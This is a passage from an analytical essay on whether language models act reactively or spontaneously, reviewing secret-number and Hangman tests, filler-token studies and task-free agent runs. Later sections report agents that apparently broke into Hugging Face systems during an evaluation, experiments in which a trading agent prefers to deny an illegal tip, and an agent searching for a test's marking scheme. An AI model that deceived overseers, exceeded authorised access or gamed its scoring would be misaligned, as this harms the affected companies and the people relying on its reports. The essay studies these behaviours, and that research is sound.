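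A model barely perceives these effects. When Kulveit and colleagues were writing, companies trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and the training mostly didn't include the results of what the previous generation had done. An animal that pushes a branch, by contrast, sees and feels it move at once. A model's own words do immediately become part of its input, but nothing inherently separates them from words that came from outside. The researchers compare this to a person who can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences.

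Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close the gap, and described three ways to do it, each with faster feedback than the last. Later models could learn from web text that earlier models had written, developers could train a model on its conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously while in use. They predicted that faster feedback would make models more aware of themselves. They illustrated this with a thought experiment in which a person has to find herself on live feeds from dozens of security cameras. Knowing her own hair colour would help, but waving a hand is also highly effective.

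In an agent program, the model writes a command, the program runs it, and the result becomes part of the text that the model reads next. If the model edits some code and a test fails, it can read about the failure within seconds. The model's own actions therefore produce many of its stimuli, and the user's original request explains less and less of what it does. But the weights don't change, so whatever the model learns this way lasts only as long as the program keeps the text.

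*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) extends the account to such agents. It defines an action, roughly, as something that becomes more likely when the system believes it will happen. A goal is an outcome the system expects only because of its own actions. For someone about to drink a glass of water, "I will be hydrated" can be a goal, but "the sun will rise" can't. The definition doesn't yet cover long-term goals, such as winning an Olympic medal, which people pursue even when they think success is unlikely.

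Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that a closed loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions. Today's agents do change the world, but this is weak evidence for the claim because developers use reinforcement learning to train them to complete tasks. The agents have probably learned to act because acting earned rewards, not because it made their input more predictable.

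An agent that receives the results of its own commands as input can work on a task for days without another message from its user. This is spontaneous in the limited sense that the activity continues without a new request. But the agent still needs a prompt to start, and when it finishes the task, it stops until something prompts it again.

### The network, the way it is run, and free will

A language model needs input, but this is a fairly trivial fact about the network, since any function does. Its inactivity between inputs comes from how people run it, and a timer or Branwen's loop would end that inactivity without changing any weights. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald warn against treating the present limits of research on language models as limits in principle. The same caution applies to claims that language models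 have no activity of their own.

Whether present stimuli determine a language model's output depends on what counts as a stimulus. The whole text so far, including the model's own words, determines the network's probabilities for the next token. Which token comes next also depends on the sampling method, which is a choice about how to run the model rather than a property of the network. The user's request alone determines even less of the output, especially after the model has written or done a great deal.

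Carchidi's central claim is about freedom in a philosophical sense. He notes that Chomsky uses "stimulus-free" to mean "uncaused", and if human speech is uncaused, no amount of sampling or feedback would give a model the same property. An engineer can rerun a model with the same text and random numbers and get the same reply, apart from rounding differences, but nobody can return a person to the same state to test whether she would say something else.

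We can demonstrate that a model's output has causes, but that doesn't show that human speech lacks them. Carchidi himself allows that science may one day explain ordinary speech. Experiments can test what an agent does when nobody gives it a task, but none of the experiments on language models tests whether people are free in Chomsky's sense.

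## What does the distinction predict, and do the predictions hold?

If "reactive" describes something real about language models, a reactive system should behave differently from a spontaneous or deliberating one in some experiments. One possible experiment is the game twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued that a chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and picks an object only when someone asks what it was.

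The first row of the table gives their prediction. The other rows are inferences from the definitions of reaction, deliberation and spontaneity.

| Situation | A purely reactive system | A spontaneous or deliberating system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks it to think of a secret object | Produces an object only when a question requires one | Chooses an object and keeps it |
| It gets more time to think but no new evidence | Keeps the same estimate | May revise its estimate |
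| It runs without a task | Stops, repeats itself or follows cues in its instructions | Chooses projects and pursues them |
| It has a task | Pursues only the aims in its instructions | Sometimes pursues aims that nobody set |
| It is waiting for a message | Does nothing | Keeps thinking |

### Thinking of a number

Consistent answers don't show that a host has chosen anything. Suppose the host is meant to choose a secret number from 1 to 4, and the first question is whether it is even. A host who chose a number at random says yes half the time. So does a host who chose nothing, but for each question draws a number at random from those that fit the earlier answers, uses it to answer, and then forgets it. After a yes to the first question, for example, this host draws from 2 and 4. Any given series of answers is equally likely to come from either host.

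*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) simulated both hosts in Bulls and Cows, a game in which the player guesses a five-digit number and learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. The player needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either host.

Real chatbots can do much worse than a host with no secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. It claimed to have chosen a number every time, but between the fourth and seventh turns it reached a point where no number could satisfy all its answers. In one game, only 73685 fit its first six answers. When the player guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that only two of the digits were right. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted its own answers, and in the other it said that it had forgotten.

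Five games are a small sample, and a chatbot that remembers its number can still miscount the matching digits. Shanahan and colleagues suggested a test that requires no counting. The player gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the chatbot generate that reply again. If the chatbot chose an object at the start, it should name the same one each time.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, applied a similar test to four open models. After four turns of Hangman, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether its word was a particular one that fit the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word revealed in the first copy and rejected the rest. The models passed in 2 to 12% of games, but in 82 to 98% when the program carried their hidden reasoning over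 from one turn to the next.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They then asked about each number in a separate copy of the conversation, with 200 trials per number. If a model has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, the probabilities must satisfy

P(yes to "Is it 1?") + P(yes to "Is it 2?") + … + P(yes to "Is it 10?") = 1

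For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05, so they almost always said no. A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model made a choice, because a model that said yes 10% of the time to every number would get the same total. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 for numbers up to 10 but 2.18 for numbers up to 3, so it often said yes to more than one number.

Huang and colleagues conclude that language models are "reactive post-hoc solvers", but another of their experiments supports this less well. GPT-4o had to keep a secret object in mind and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games, and in only 27.5% when the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and other properties. Most of the failures must therefore have had a cause other than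 the model having no object in mind.

### Did the secret change, or was there none?

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which they secretly chose one of ten options. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which option it had chosen. When the options were numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed on every turn. For every model, the answer changed at least once in nearly every game. Letting models reason first made the answers steadier in some cases and less steady in others. The researchers interpret the changes as drift in an internal belief.

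Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, offers the simpler explanation that the models had no chosen option that could drift. He asked Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the network was in the same state. When he then asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the options.

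He also ran the game with instructions stating that the secret choice was number 8. Both models then gave that option a probability of about 99.9%, and the drift almost disappeared. When he let a model name an option and left its answer in the conversation, it preferred the same option later in about 99% of cases. Models can evidently keep to a choice that is in their text.

### What could the cached activations hold?

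Kocakir and Ugurdag argue that the cached activations cannot store a secret number, because the text determines everything in the cache. They conclude that a number the model decides on but never writes down "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware".

That claim holds for a random choice, because an ordinary model's only source of randomness by design is token sampling, but it is too strong for a choice that follows a rule. Suppose training had taught a model to use 7 whenever someone asks it to think of a number. The activations at the end of the request could encode the 7, and the model could retrieve it through attention for every later answer. Anyone with the network could recompute those activations from the text, but the model would still have made the choice before the first question. It could also vary the number based on its own sampled words, using 7 after writing "Done" and 4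 after writing "Okay, I have one".

The same point limits a theorem by Baldelli and colleagues. They conclude that a model that sees only the public conversation can't answer consistently with a fixed secret while keeping the player uncertain. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached "c_t", so that the word could be "cat" or "cot", and the player guesses the letter A. The model should say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "cot", but its probability of saying yes is the same in both cases, so it can't be right in both. However, a model that always chooses "cat" can be consistent and still keep the player uncertain, because it never has to give the right answer for "cot". The proof therefore rules out a word chosen privately at random, but not every choice the model leaves unwritten.

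Activations can carry content that a model isn't writing about. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* found that telling the model to think about a concept strengthened its representation of that concept while it wrote an unrelated sentence. But the prompt had named the concept, so the model didn't have to choose it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool.

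Chatbots show little sign of using a fixed rule to choose secrets. GPT-4o comes closest in Huang and colleagues' tests. With almost deterministic sampling, it confirmed 7 in about 90% of trials and rarely confirmed any other number up to 10. The forum post *There is no one there* describes a more typical result, from a Mistral model set to be deterministic. In two games with the same opening but a different first question, the model's number was greater than fifty in one and not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 also failed the test.

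Some readers objected that a deterministic model can't choose at random, so the test might have prevented the model from making a choice rather than shown that it couldn't store one. But a model that chose by a fixed rule would have passed. Another reader blamed training more than architecture, because training does little to reward this skill. Luo and colleagues' results give that view some support. When they trained a Qwen model to keep its answers close to its first one, its answer changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%.

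Secret-choice tests separate the hypotheses, and most of the results favour the reactive one. When a chatbot without private text says it has thought of a number, it usually hasn't. But the result depends on both the network and the software around it. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default, so such a model could write down a number that the user can't see. One reader of the forum post compared a chatbot without private text to a person who wakes up with no memory of yesterday and reads in a transcript that they had picked a number. That person would also fail the test, even if they could deliberate well.

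### More thinking without new evidence

People sometimes change their minds about a question without learning anything new. A language model's answer can change in this way if the model writes more tokens, but not if it only waits. A written chain of thought is a poor test of deliberation because it also gives the model new text to react to. Filler, such as a row of dots, largely avoids this problem.

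If a system's answer depended only on the evidence, filler shouldn't change it. In one of Brauer and colleagues' tasks, models had to recall two numerical facts and add them. Adding 50 numbers as filler after the question raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, a large open model, from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question didn't help, which suggests that the model used the extra tokens to work on the problem.

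But some kinds of filler change how a model interprets its instructions, as any other part of a prompt can. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested different kinds on a Qwen3 model that could already solve 90.6% of a set of multiplication problems. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The names of animals or fruits lowered it almost to zero, and the model began writing long answers instead of short ones.

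These results show that a model's answer can still change after the model has the evidence, but they don't show that the model deliberates. A network can calculate a single answer more accurately by spreading the work over more tokens, without comparing that answer with any other.

We would learn more from the direction of a change. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's confidence at the start and end of its output to test whether it systematically moves towards its existing view, whatever the evidence. A model that starts at 60% and ends near 70% every time fails this martingale test, because its reasoning predictably strengthens its first reaction. If it ends at 40% half the time and 80% the other half, it passes because the average is still 60%, and its reasoning has added something that the first reaction didn't contain. If the final estimates are also more accurate than the initial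 ones, that is good evidence of useful deliberation.

Reasoning mostly made the 32-billion-parameter forecasting model surer of its first choice, whereas DeepSeek-R1 abandoned a confident answer about Python code. To tell reaction from deliberation, researchers therefore need to look at how a model's estimates change as it reasons, not just how much it reasons, and the result depends on the task.

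### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) built a program that runs a language model without giving it a task. The model works in cycles, and its final text in each cycle becomes its input for the next. It can save notes to a memory and send messages to a human operator, who replies but usually doesn't start a conversation. He ran six leading models of the time three times each, with ten cycles per run.

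He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In systematic production, an agent gives itself a project and carries it out. In methodological self-inquiry, it runs experiments on its own behaviour. In recursive conceptualization, it develops philosophical ideas about its own nature.

| Model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
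| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent started with ant colonies, whose members leave chemical trails to guide each other to food. It invented a routing algorithm with a second kind of trail that marks paths to avoid, then worked out some of the mathematics. It wrote a program to test the idea and, although it couldn't run it, found four bugs by tracing through the code. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle. The prediction was wrong, so the agent planned to predict only the type of action next time.

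Three of the six models each followed a single pattern in all three runs. If each run's pattern had been random, in the proportions Szeider found overall, three or more models would have been this consistent only about 3% of the time. The low sampling temperatures (0 to 0.2) probably made repeated runs more alike, but they can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok ran at a temperature of 0 and produced all three patterns. Szeider also derived the patterns from these same runs, so the consistency needs testing on new runs.

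The main objection is that these agents did receive prompts. Their instructions described an agent that was "designed for continuous exploration", existed in cycles, and "must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that starts exploring or writes about its strange existence is doing roughly what this text suggests. The loop also supplies a new prompt whenever the agent would otherwise stop.

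The operator may also have influenced the agents. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini, which mostly investigated or theorised about themselves, sent an average of 5.3 to 8.3 messages per run, while GPT-5, o3 and Grok sent 0.7 to 2.3. The operator told one Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, and gave it examples of emergence when it asked. These replies could have encouraged the agents to examine themselves, although agents already interested in their own nature may also have had more questions.

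The objection is right that the agents didn't start or keep going by themselves, since the program started them and kept them running. It is less able to explain what they chose to do. Nothing in the instructions mentions ants, and the same instructions led GPT-5 to build things and Opus to philosophise. That difference must come from the models' training, and each agent's own earlier text then shaped what it did next. Researchers could measure the influence of the instructions by rewriting them, for example by removing every mention of exploration and cycles. If GPT-5 still built things and Opus still philosophised, the patterns would be much better evidence of stable tendencies.

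### Two copies in conversation

The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes tests in which two copies of the model talked to each other without a task. The conversations became steadily more alike. In 90 to 100% of them, the copies turned to consciousness and their own existence, and many then moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual themes. The same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of tests in which the model had a specific task or role.

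A person starts such a conversation, but after that each copy responds only to text the two have written, so the opening message doesn't determine where the conversation goes. However, these conversations turn to consciousness so predictably that it hardly looks like free choice. A slight preference can produce the same result. If each copy writes a little more about consciousness than the last message did, the subject will take over after enough replies, even if neither copy aims to discuss it.

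If this explanation is right, the final subject should depend more on the model than on the opening message. Szeider's results for the closely related Opus 4.1 fit that, since all three of its runs turned to philosophy. But both models are old by late-2026 standards, and a newer model with different training could well drift towards another subject.

### Aims that nobody set

An agent could also show initiative while working on a task. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had coordinated with each other although nobody had told them to. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

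Shkolnikov argues that this incident is strong evidence of the agents' abilities but not of aims of their own. The prompt gave them the goal of developing a working exploit. The surrounding program kept calling the models and returning the results of their actions until it reached a stopping condition.

It is hard to count how often agents pursue aims that nobody set, because a new way of pursuing an assigned aim can look like a new aim. An agent told to get a high score may start searching for the marking scheme. Nobody asked it to, but the search still serves the goal in its instructions. A convincing case would be an agent that kept pursuing something under many different instructions, even when it no longer helped with the task.

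Shkolnikov's experiments vary the instructions in this way, although they test concealment rather than initiative. A model plays a trading agent that has made money from an illegal tip, and he measures how strongly it prefers to deny having received the tip. Telling the agent that its objective was to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for denial by 12 percentage points when denial protected the gains. If Gemma had been pursuing that objective, the instruction should have lowered the preference when denial would forfeit the gains, but it still raised it by 3 points. For Qwen, the two increases were 9 and 4 points.

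The models may therefore have been responding to the kind of character described rather than working out what would make money. But the evidence is weak, because the models did poorly on questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs, and Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory.

In another experiment, he gave the agent a goal and a reason to hide the tip, and in some runs also told it how. The explicit tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so both models relied heavily on instructions for a strategy that their goal already favoured. Both are fairly small, and the strongest agents may need much less help.

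Shkolnikov counts a goal as external, rather than the model's own, if the prompt, the surrounding program or the training could have supplied it. Everything a model does comes from its training, its input and random sampling, so it is hard to see how any model could meet this standard. People might not meet it either, because evolution and upbringing supply many of their goals. A more useful standard would be whether a goal persists when the instructions and the surrounding program change, whatever its origin.

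By that standard, the prediction about initiative can distinguish between the hypotheses, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it holds. Szeider's results are some evidence against the agents having strong aims of their own. In 18 runs, no agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended, even though most could have raised either subject with the operator.

### Thinking while the user is silent

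In conversation, people often plan a reply while the other person is still talking. Developers can have a chatbot do something similar by running the model during pauses to guess what the user may say next and prepare parts of possible replies. In simulations of real-time conversation, this makes the exchange more efficient without reducing the quality of the replies.

A model can also study a document before anyone asks about it. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Lin and colleagues gave models the background to a mathematics problem and let them write down useful inferences before seeing the question. After seeing it, the models needed about a fifth as much computation to reach the same accuracy. Preparation helps most when questions are easy to predict from the background, since otherwise many of the inferences go unused.

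A developer can add or remove this activity without changing the network, as with Branwen's daydreaming loop, so the prediction about idle time tests only how the developer runs the model.

A timer doesn't make a system spontaneous in a very interesting sense either. An alarm clock rings without anyone touching it because someone set it earlier. A system that thinks every ten minutes also starts without a new message, but we learn nothing about the model from when it starts. We could learn more from what it thinks about, if it returned to a problem that it had left unsolved and that nobody had mentioned since.

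In a better test, researchers would give an agent several problems and let it decide when to run again and which problem to work on. If it scheduled more time for the problems it had found difficult, and stopped when further work no longer helped, its activity would depend on its own assessment of its progress and not just on a timetable that someone else had set.
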